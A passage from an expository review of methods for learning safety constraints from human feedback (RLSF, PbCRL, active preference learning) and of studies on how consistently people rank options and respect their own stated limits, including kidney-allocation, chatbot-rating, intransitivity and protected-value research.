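With enough correct labels, RLSF's only mistake is to treat some safe steps as unsafe. An unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe, so the program never classes one as safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that any behaviour that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. But the robot may avoid large parts of the town that are safe. This overcaution is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step, which requires someone to label every step.

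In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reward earned by the best run with access to the true cost. To save the evaluator's time, RLSF requests feedback only on trajectories with enough unfamiliar situations, and in one comparison it needed about 1,950 questions.

### Why rare disasters disappear from the average

Li and colleagues want to learn both the cost and the threshold, so they collect comparisons and safety labels together. Their method, PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning), handles labels in the same way as Safe RLHF. The program sets the learned cost of the imaginary trajectory at the threshold to 0, so for a trajectory with learned cost C,

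P(safe) = 1/(1 + exp(C)).

A trajectory with a cost of −2 has an 88% chance of being labeled safe, and one with a cost of 2 has a 12% chance.

This provides the zero point that rankings lack, but the labels don't show how far a bad trajectory exceeds the threshold. Li and colleagues argue that the standard model therefore underestimates rare, very large costs.

For example, suppose the courier's owner accepts an average of 20 metres of playground per trip. On each of nine trips the robot crosses 10 metres, but on the tenth it gets stuck by the sandpit and drives around for 400 metres. The average is 49 metres, which is over her limit. She labels nine trips safe and one unsafe.

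A program might give each of the nine safe trips a cost of −2 and the bad one a cost of 4. These costs rank all the trips correctly and put the safe trips below the threshold of 0 and the bad one above it. But their average is −1.4, which is also below the threshold, so the program wrongly classifies the robot as complying. The bad trip would need a cost above 18 to change that. Raising its cost that far would barely improve the fit to the labels, because a cost of 4 already gives the unsafe label a probability of 98%.

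Li and colleagues add what they call a *dead zone*, a strip of width d just above the threshold. For a trajectory that the person labelled unsafe, the program now calculates

P(unsafe) = 1/(1 + exp(d − C)).

With d = 1, an unsafe trajectory must have a cost of 5 to reach the same 98%. The program therefore gives unsafe trajectories higher costs, which raises the average. Li and colleagues prove that when the program trains on the labels alone, the dead zone makes high costs more common.

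The proof doesn't show that the costs become high enough. In the example, a dead zone of 1 raises the cost of the bad trip from about 4 to about 5, which leaves the average below 0. The dead zone would have to be wider than 14. It would also add about the same cost to a trip that went over the limit by one metre as to one that went over by hundreds. So the method still needs the right width, which depends on how bad the bad trips are.

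PbCRL trains its cost model in two stages. The first uses a stored set of answers and keeps the dead zone fixed. In the second, while the robot is learning its task, the program collects answers to a few more questions and adjusts the dead zone until the model predicts as many violations as the labels contain. This check is sensible, but it counts violations without measuring their size. In the example, one trip in ten is over the limit whether the robot drives 40 metres or 400 metres through the playground on that trip.

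Li and colleagues also give the cost model a bonus for assigning clearly different costs to different trajectories, because a robot learns slowly when everything it tries gets about the same cost. On one task, the bonus lowered the true cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4 and raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4. A bonus ten times as large ruined the training, and the final reward fell to 6.5.

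### What PbCRL achieves

Most of the tests use simulated robots. In Goal, a robot drives to a target past obstacles. In Push, it must move a box to the target, and in Button, it must press the right button while some of the obstacles move. Each collision adds 1 to the cost. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot runs forward and incurs a cost whenever it goes too fast. The table gives the average true cost, with the average reward in brackets. The "Standard model" column gives results for Safe RLHF's way of fitting costs, adapted to robots. It uses safety labels as well as comparisons, but no dead zone.

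| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 (23.50) | 18.50 (23.41) | 26.97 (24.26) | 8.20 (5.78) |
| Push, 35 | 36.17 (4.77) | 34.86 (3.20) | 41.85 (4.09) | 20.05 (1.07) |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 (8.96) | 37.51 (8.73) | 50.78 (9.01) | 4.26 (−2.01) |
| Walker2d, 5 | 4.88 (3057) | 4.62 (2659) | 4.91 (2807) | 3.66 (2415) |

The standard model exceeds the limit in all three tasks with obstacles, while PbCRL stays just below it. But in Walker2d, the standard model also stays within the limit and earns more reward than PbCRL. The dead zone seems to help most when one accident can lead to others, the case Li and colleagues designed it for.

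The Button result also shows that a model can predict people's answers well and still be unsafe. The standard model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL (82% against 80%), yet its robot exceeded the limit by more than 10. Accuracy measures how often the model gets an answer right, so badly underestimating the costs of a few trajectories hardly affects it.

RLSF performs much worse here than in its own paper. Chirra and colleagues report a reward of 24.65 on a version of Goal with a limit of 40, compared with 26.16 for the best run that used the true cost. But they labelled every step in that task. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's excessive caution to feedback on longer stretches of behaviour, so its results in the table partly reflect the kind of labels it received.

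The true cost depends heavily on the width of the dead zone. In Goal, it was 28.05 without a dead zone, 27.46 with a width of 0.1, 18.50 with a width of 1 and 16.49 with a width of 2. Li and colleagues could tell that 1 was the best choice because they knew the true cost, which an engineer working with a real owner would not know.

### Who answered the questions?

In nearly all of these experiments, no person gave the feedback. Papadimitriou and Brown took their trajectories from trained programs and report no human raters. Chirra and colleagues labelled the data for RLSF with a script that looked up the true cost, and they suggest trying the method with real people. Li and colleagues also used a script for the robot tasks and two driving tasks, and it answered 20,000 questions for each method. At ten seconds per question, a person would need about 56 hours to answer the questions for one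 method.

The script's questions would also be hard for a person to answer. In Goal, a run with 20 collisions is safe and one with 21 is unsafe, so a person would have to count collisions over the 1,000 steps of each run.

These experiments test whether an algorithm can recover a known rule from answers that follow it. This is a fair first test, and the rule must be known because nobody can measure how far an inferred constraint is from the one in a person's head. But a researcher wrote the cost and threshold into the script that generates the answers, so those answers can't show whether people judge behaviour this way, or whether they would give the same answers twice.

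Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies, although an appendix tests what happens when some of the answers are wrong. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) infer what users want from a robot that rearranges objects, and their main test varies how noisy the users' choices are. But these users are simulated too, so the researchers programmed the errors.

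Li and colleagues did use human judgments in one experiment, which applied PbCRL to a small language model using comparisons and labels from the Safe RLHF dataset. Another AI model judged the resulting answers, and PbCRL won 82.1% of the harmlessness comparisons while Safe RLHF won 76.5%. Nobody knows the true cost here, so the experiment can't show whether PbCRL found the constraint that the annotators had in mind. It was also an easy test of a constraint, because helpful answers in this dataset tend to be harmless as well. A model trained only to be helpful, with no cost, still won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons.

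### Asking people about real routes

Some studies do ask people to compare robot routes. In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between pairs of routes over different types of terrain. The program inferred how much each type should count against a route, so the study concerns rewards rather than constraints. The researchers told participants that routes over grass might use more energy, and they scored the program by how closely its weights matched a set they had fixed beforehand, rather than the participants' own preferences.

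*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru et al., 2019) comes much closer to the courier's case. Participants planned the traffic of a transport robot in a simulated factory based on the layout of a real one. They drew their own rules on a map: one-way and two-way roads, zones with a speed limit, and areas the robot should avoid. The program then showed them a route that followed all the rules and a faster one that broke some, and they chose the one they preferred.

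Each rule has a hidden weight, measured in time, that works like the courier's penalty, so each choice between routes limits what the weights can be. If a participant chooses a 7-minute route through an area to avoid over a 10-minute route around it, that rule's weight is at most 3 minutes. When two routes break several rules, the choice limits a combination of weights. The program keeps every set of weights that fits all the choices so far.

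The program starts by giving each prohibition a weight equal to the sum of all travel times on the map. No shortcut can save that much, so every prohibition is effectively a ban at first, and people's choices can only relax it. The program usually asks about the alternative that would save the most time. It stops when every set of weights that is still possible leads to the same routes on that map, even if the exact weights remain uncertain.

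Nearly all participants accepted routes that broke some of their own rules. The robot's tasks became 14% faster on average within 20 choices, a far more realistic number than 20,000. People's rules also became more alike, and those whose rules had slowed the robot most gained the most from the questions.

The program needed so few answers because the participants had already drawn where each rule applied, and it only had to learn how much each rule mattered. PBICRL and PbCRL have to learn more from the answers. The stakes were also low. The instructions described the rules as a way to guide the robot, which avoided obstacles in any case, so breaking a rule didn't endanger anyone. Someone who would let the robot cross an area of avoidance to save two minutes may still refuse to let it cross a playground.

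The 14% is also a measure of speed. People accepted faster routes, but there was no independent record of what each rule was worth to them to check the weights against. The program also treats every choice as free of error. If a participant whose true weight is 5 minutes clicks on the 7-minute route by mistake, the program infers that the weight is at most 3 minutes and permanently rules out the true value.

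## How consistently people rank

The program in the factory study treated every choice as final, which is safe only if people would make the same choice again. Researchers test this consistency in three ways.

Researchers can test how consistently someone ranks options by repeating a question. If the courier's owner prefers the road on Monday and the shortcut on Thursday, though the routes haven't changed, her answer is unstable. Researchers can also change how they present the question, for example by swapping the left and right options or writing "the grass by the swings" instead of "the playground". A third test is to look for cycles. If she prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A, no fixed reward fits all three choices, because A would need a higher reward than itself.

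People can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand route gives the same answer when a question reappears unchanged, but picks the other route if the two swap sides.

### Reversals that a fixed reward predicts

If the owner changes her answer, it doesn't follow that her preferences changed, since the Bradley–Terry model allows for errors around a fixed reward. If she picks the better route with probability P, two separate answers to the same question differ with probability 2P(1 − P). With β = 1, this gives:

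| Lead of the better route | Chance that she picks it | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 73% | 39% |
| 2 minutes | 88% | 21% |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 9% |
| 5 minutes | 99.3% | 1.3% |

The same owner with a fixed reward could therefore contradict herself on 39% of repeated questions or on about 1%, depending on which routes the engineer chose. A high reversal rate may only mean that many questions compared routes with nearly equal rewards, so the raw rate can't rule out a fixed reward.

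Other patterns would be harder to reconcile with one. For example, she might often reverse herself when one route is far ahead, her answers might drift further apart as the weeks pass, or a change of wording might push them in one direction.

### The same kidney patients, several times over

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants answered 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. Six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed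 the attention checks, so the results describe fairly diligent people.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent on the two questions where one patient was better on seven of the eight features. They were less consistent when the advantages were evenly split, for instance when each patient was better on four.

These percentages understate how often people contradict themselves. Keswani and colleagues count how often a person gives their most common answer, not how often two of their answers agree. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will, if asked twice, contradict themselves 32% of the time. With few repeats, even random answers would differ from the usual one less than 50% of the time on average, because whichever patient is chosen more often counts as the usual choice. A person who flipped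 a coin for all six answers in three sessions would depart from their usual answer only about 34% of the time. On the hardest questions, participants departed from theirs more than half as often as that.

People were more likely to change their answers when a model based on their other choices gave the two patients similar scores, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide.

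Keswani and colleagues also looked for *model instability*, meaning changes in how a person seems to weigh the features. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so the models from two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person never changed. But imprecision alone wouldn't make sessions a week apart agree less than sessions two days apart, so some people's weights probably did change.

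When the researchers split participants at the median on both measures, 147 people had stable answers and stable models, and 153 had neither. The other 104 were stable on only one measure. People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from people's choices alone. People who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature.

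Instability also made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's answers, error rates were 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since even a perfect model of someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will be wrong the other 20%. But for the unstable group, errors also became more frequent the more questions people had answered since the session used for training. Constant noise wouldn't cause this increase, which was clear for three of the four training sessions.

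The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients, and the study covered only days. Transplant doctors might judge more consistently, and anyone's judgments might change more over a longer period.

### How much of this is carelessness?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by many of the same researchers, helps show whether people answer inconsistently because the questions are hard or because they are careless. It also asked people to compare kidney patients, but held up to ten sessions over two weeks. Its main results come from 52 people who saw the same six comparisons twice in each session. The researchers chose three comparisons on which nearly everyone would agree and three that would divide people.

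Participants gave their usual answer 99.0–99.6% of the time on the three uncontroversial comparisons and 85.8–87.9% of the time on the controversial ones. The difference was smaller in a first study with 19 people and simpler patients, at 99.0–99.5% against 89.7–95.3%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the main study answered all six comparisons the same way every time.

Random slips should affect easy questions as often as hard ones. People departed from their usual answer on easy questions at most 1% of the time, so slips can explain only about 1 point of the 12–14% on hard questions. That 1% is well below the 5% of wrong answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their model. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Boerstler and colleagues recruited people with good records and discarded any session with a failed attention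 check, so crowdworkers hurrying through a dull task may slip more often.

Haste doesn't explain the reversals either. On each controversial comparison, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so they seem to have been hesitating. For one pair of patients, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual ones took 9.1 seconds.

To check how much of the models' instability came from the fitting itself, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who applied a fixed list of rules without error, then fitted a separate model to each session's answers. The models for different sessions agreed on 89% of all possible comparisons, compared with 83% for real participants. Imprecise fitting alone could therefore account for more than half of the apparent change in real participants' models.

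### Ratings of chatbots and harmful requests

The kidney studies changed the order of the patients and features but never the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for effects of wording and repetition in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated replies from chatbots. In PluriHarms, 100 people used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

Neither dataset was designed to ask people the same question twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical questions that the same person had rated. They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

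By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM rate rose to 54.9% when Ghafouri and colleagues drew on a much wider pool of pairs with the same similarity threshold. Different scores aren't always contradictory. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt or the chatbot's reply differed, so a person could reasonably score them differently.

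The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves judged that four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one such pair, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater had correctly given the more harmful request a clearly higher score.

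The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged that the two requests in each pair ask for the same thing in different words. People scored the two requests within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for unsafe instructions for running a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

It is less clear that the wording caused these differences. The wording probably did matter for the reactor request, since the average score across all raters fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when it changed. In the second pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. People moved in both directions, as they might have if they had read the same request twice. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so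 its data can't settle this. In the third pair, two harmless questions about executives at a bank, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

PRISM contains exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for such repeats differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference about the reply. But they selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often.

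A rating can also change without the ranking changing. A polite greeting could get 50, meaning "nothing special", or 100, meaning "nothing wrong with it". If a person scores everything 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday, every rating changes but the order stays the same. The results are better evidence about safety labels than about rankings, since a label also depends on where the person sets the cutoff.

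### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people's inconsistency leans in one direction, so an engineer can't simply average it out. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in that person's scores for randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores for related requests were about as scattered as their scores for randomly chosen ones.

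People with below-median ratios rated content 13.19 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Age, education, politics and the other traits tested predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't use them to screen for it in advance.

However, this measure doesn't use repeated questions, and requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose one person gives 95 to every request that mentions self-harm, while another gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for instructions. The second person is more lenient on average and has more scattered scores, but perhaps only because they read the requests more carefully. The 13-point gap could come partly from raters like these.

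The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the verdict on a request. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and classed the request as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Removing the high-inconsistency raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests, which would be a large effect on labels used to train a safety system.

But in Ghafouri and colleagues' detailed results, 17 requests flip when only the more consistent half of raters remains, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half remains. Some requests are evidently so close to the line that changing the set of raters flips them, and dropping a random half would show how many. A stricter verdict is also not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the models trained on such data.

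### Do people's choices go round in circles?

Like a reversal, a cycle can occur by chance when someone is nearly indifferent between the options, although it seems like better evidence against a fixed reward. If three routes are equally good and the owner in effect flips a coin for each pair, her three choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore ask about each pair many times.

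In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence that some people really have cyclical preferences. He used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He expected people choosing between neighbouring gambles to ignore the small difference in chance and take the bigger prize. Between the first and last gambles, he expected the difference in chance to be too large to ignore, so people would choose the safer gamble and complete a cycle.

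*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky gave 18 students a short test and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the student chose it more than half the time, and by this rule five of the eight had significant cycles. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in his statistics, and only one of the eight still had significant cycles.

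Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to the rule itself. They describe a student who, three times a week, offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always chooses the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking on any one day has no cycle, although the totals look like one.

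To allow for such people, Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person has a consistent ranking at every moment but not always the same one. This still limits the choices that can occur. For any three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C each 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, would exceed it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce those choices.

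One of Tversky's eight students clearly broke the limit, and a second was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. One student clearly broke the limit, in two of the sets. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, also reports that recent replications did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

The dispute isn't over. Ranyard and colleagues review later analyses that applied a different statistical method to Tversky's data and four replications. Those analyses found strong evidence against the adviser kind of explanation for about a quarter of participants, though "strong" here can mean odds of little more than three to one. In Ranyard and colleagues' own analysis, many participants' choices were best fitted by models that allow cycles and in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. Most people's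 choices can still be explained without cycles, even for gambles that Tversky designed to produce them.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) also describes cycles as relatively rare, and proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking built from pairwise choices. Counts of cycles are easy to misread, because in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, some sets of answers that fitted consistent rankings perfectly contained no cycles and others contained dozens.

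The lack of cycles also doesn't show that a person's reward is fixed. The adviser passes the test, but no single set of rewards predicts her choices, because they depend on the day. A robot that learned her average preference would be wrong about what she prefers on most days.

A courier's owner could fall into Tversky's pattern if she ignored small differences in distance. Suppose four routes cross 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres of playground, and each is a minute faster than the one before. She might ignore the extra 10 metres between neighbouring routes and choose the faster one each time, yet prefer the 10-metre route to the 40-metre one. This is a risk for an owner who tolerates some crossing. For an owner who forbids all crossing, the difference between the road and any of these routes is never small enough to ignore.

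### Clear-cut and close comparisons

People seem to answer more consistently when they value one option much more than the other overall. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how highly each participant valued each patient. On the controversial comparisons, participants whose values for the two patients were further apart changed their answers less. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and people still gave their usual answer 99.0% of the time.

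The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. With β = 1, a person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a gap of about 1.8 between the options, and one who gives it 99.4% of the time has a gap of about 5. Both figures can occur without any change in the person's reward.

A small recent retest of chatbot replies suggests the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68.0%). They chose it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

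With so few answers, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The 32% who didn't repeat their choice may also include people who moved to "about the same", which the scale allowed. But even strong preferences were much less stable here than choices in the easy kidney comparisons, so people who say one reply is much better may not think so later.

This pattern favours constraints if they produce clear-cut comparisons. An owner who forbids crossing the playground should choose the road as reliably as people chose the obvious kidney patient, and an engineer would need few repeats to be sure of the owner's answer. The kidney data give some indirect support for this. Keswani and colleagues found that people who decided mainly by one or two features were more stable than people who weighed many, and a ban is an extreme case of deciding by one feature.

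Participants hardly had to give anything up in the easy kidney questions, though, because one patient was better in every respect that differed, or in all but one. A constraint question always involves a sacrifice, since the owner's refusal shows nothing unless the forbidden route is faster. The kidney studies don't test whether people stay at 99% when the sacrifice is large. The reactor request is a reason for caution, because nearly a quarter of raters moved by more than 30 points when the wording changed, even though the researchers thought the request was plainly dangerous.

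Soft constraints have a further difficulty. If the owner tolerates about 15 metres of playground, she can easily label a 2-metre crossing acceptable and a 40-metre crossing unacceptable. But she is likely to waver over 14 and 16 metres, and an algorithm needs those labels to find her threshold.

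## Whether people's choices respect the limits they state

Rankings can reveal a constraint only if people follow it when they rank. In the factory study, participants readily broke rules they had drawn themselves, but little was at stake. Researchers in marketing, psychology and transport economics have compared people's choices with firmer limits, including some that people called absolute.

### Products that buyers had ruled out

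Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate how much buyers value each feature of a product. People judge whole products, such as laptops that differ in price, brand and memory, and a program works out a value for each price, brand and amount of memory. To shorten the interview, some surveys first ask which features are "completely unacceptable". Someone who calls a price of $2,895 completely unacceptable should reject every laptop at that price, however good it is.

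People often don't respect the limits they state. Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988), in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, found that respondents who had called certain features "completely unacceptable" often ignored those answers when they later judged complete products. The form of the instructions also made a difference, so some people may not have taken "completely unacceptable" as a promise to reject every product with that feature.

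Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992), in *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, compared ways of using such answers for prediction. One model removed every product with an unacceptable feature. Another kept the product and gave the feature the finite value it would have received if the person had treated it as unacceptable but the survey had never asked about unacceptable features. The second model, which in the courier's terms used a penalty instead of a ban, predicted better in a survey that adapted its questions to earlier answers. Mehta and colleagues needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the accuracy of a model that ignored the stated limits, so the limits were still informative.

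Sawtooth Software, which makes survey programs of this kind, advises against asking the question because respondents rule out features too readily. Respondents who rule out a price lose nothing by it until they find an otherwise excellent laptop at that price.

### Things people say they would never trade

People may hold more firmly to limits on harm than to limits on laptops. Psychologists call something a *protected value* if a person says they would not give it up for any benefit. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca proposed that these values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. In *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), Ritov and Baron found support for this in three experiments, where people with protected values objected more strongly to causing harm than to letting it happen.

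That matters for how an algorithm represents a constraint. An owner with a rule about actions might refuse one crossing of the playground today even if that crossing would prevent ten next week. A program that adds up the metres of playground crossed would recommend it.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how absolute people's stated limits are. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 acts, such as felling an entire old-growth forest, and on average called 57% of them unacceptable whatever the benefit. When the interviewer asked for exceptions, the students thought of one for about half of these acts, but they withdrew only about 10% of their limits.

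A later experiment included acts that participants did not have to reconsider. The share of protected values fell by 14 percentage points when people tried to think of exceptions and rose by 2 points when they didn't. Those who tried had started with an absolute limit in 51 cases. They dropped the limit in 17 cases, thought of an exception but kept the limit in 16, and couldn't think of an exception in 18. The instructions encouraged them to find exceptions by suggesting that people who call an act unacceptable could perhaps imagine a benefit that would justify it.

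In most of the exceptions, people also gave up some of one thing to save more of the same thing, such as some lives for more lives. An owner who would send the robot across the playground to warn a child of danger hasn't shown that saving any number of minutes would justify the crossing.

The next test did give a rough measure of how much risk of harm people would accept for a benefit. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Each case paired a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, with a harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Participants said how likely they were to approve the wheat at different probabilities of benefit and harm. They then chose statements that described their view, including "This is acceptable only if there is no harm". The table shows how often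 they approved when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | No absolute limit stated | Absolute limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who stated a limit approved much less often at every level of risk, so the limits were clearly related to their choices. But people didn't treat their limits as bans, or the whole right-hand column would be near zero.

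Baron and Leshner ran another experiment to test whether people had simply rounded one in 10 million down to "no harm". It varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125, as well as their probability. If people were only rounding small chances to zero, the number shouldn't matter, but it did, by about as much for protected values as for ordinary ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey didn't let anyone rate a worse case above a better one, so even careless answers would have shown the expected trend. People with protected values also accepted a one-in-10-million chance of a single harm more than half the time, which is harder to explain away.

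Comparisons between two forbidden things can also hide people's moral objections. In another of these experiments, people imagined being the US president and choosing which of two government programs to cut. When they had protected both programs, they gave one priority in 53% of cases, almost the same as for two unprotected programs (57%). But they called it morally wrong to cut one program to spare the other in 34% of the protected cases, compared with 15% of the others. An algorithm given only their choices would miss that difference.

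Psychologists have looked for other signs that a ban is real, such as indifference to quantity. Someone who forbids an act might think that doing it once is as bad as doing it ten times. However, *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports that people with protected values were less sensitive to quantity than others when asked one way, but more sensitive when asked another way.

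People can also refuse to answer because they object to the question. *What's bad is easy* describes work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues on taboo trade-offs, which people typically reject when asked to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. The courier's owner might refuse to say how many minutes a playground is worth but easily choose between two routes on a map.

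### Always choosing the faster trip

The opposite mistake is to see a rule where there is only a trade-off. In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (2007), Killi, Nossum and Veisten analysed three Norwegian surveys in which travellers chose between pairs of trips that differed in price, travel time and one or two other attributes. Each survey had several rounds of six or nine choices. Within a round, between 21% and 41% of people always chose the trip that was best on one particular attribute. Economists call this lexicographic answering, because words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, and by their second only when the first is the same.

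Someone who always chooses the faster trip may have an absolute rule, or the prices offered may have differed too little to change their choice. The surveys mostly varied each attribute by 25% around the person's usual trip. If a commuter's usual trip takes 30 minutes and costs €2, the trips offered take 22.5, 30 or 37.5 minutes and cost €1.50, €2 or €2.50. The smallest difference in time is 7.5 minutes and the largest difference in price is €1. If only price and time matter, a commuter who would pay more than €1 to save 7.5 minutes, or €8 an hour, will always choose the faster trip, but might take the slower one to save €10.

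Killi and colleagues argue that this explains most of the one-attribute answers. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of these answers came from people who had said beforehand that the range of that attribute was "very important" to them, compared with 42% among people who traded attributes off. Richer people were more likely to choose by time and, on public transport, poorer people were more likely to choose by price, as one would expect if they were weighing time against price. Few people kept to the same attribute throughout. About a fifth of the car commuters chose by time in any one round, but only 8.3% did so in all three.

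Many of these people didn't think they were following a rule either. Of the car commuters who always chose by one attribute, only 36% said afterwards that a single attribute had decided their choices. In the Oslo survey the figure was 10%. Killi and colleagues can't rule out that some people used a shortcut to get through the questions, but such answers did not become more common as the surveys went on and people grew tired.

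### Fitting a rule and a weighted sum to the same rankings

Some researchers have tried to identify such rules directly from rankings. In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) use a program that counts how many of a person's pairwise preferences each attribute would contradict if it alone decided, and puts the attribute with the fewest contradictions first. The program then tries each remaining attribute as a tie-breaker, adds the one that leaves the fewest contradictions, and continues until it runs out of attributes or ties.

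One version of the method allows cut-offs by treating several levels of an attribute as equally good. A buyer might want at least 64 megabytes of memory but see no advantage in 96. This is closer to a constraint than a strict dictionary order, in which the courier's owner would give up any amount of time to avoid one more metre of playground. With a cut-off at 15 metres, she would rank a 10-metre crossing and a road by speed alone, but put a 40-metre crossing below both at any speed. This break in her rankings would be a good clue to her threshold, but it wouldn't prove that she finds every route below it acceptable.

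However, a weighted sum can produce the same choices as these rules. Suppose three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, an option with the first feature beats any option without it. Kohli and Jedidi prove the general condition: the smallest possible step on each attribute must add more than the largest possible combined change in all the less important attributes. The commuter who always takes the faster trip meets this condition, as does an owner whose penalty for the playground exceeds every saving on offer.

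A weighted sum can always match the rule, so Kohli and Jedidi credited a person with a rule unless the weighted sum fitted significantly better. By this standard, rules were adequate for 46 of 69 business students who had each rated 16 laptops. Only 14 of the 46 fitted a strict dictionary order, while 28 needed a version with tied levels. Most of those 28 treated 64 and 96 megabytes as equivalent.

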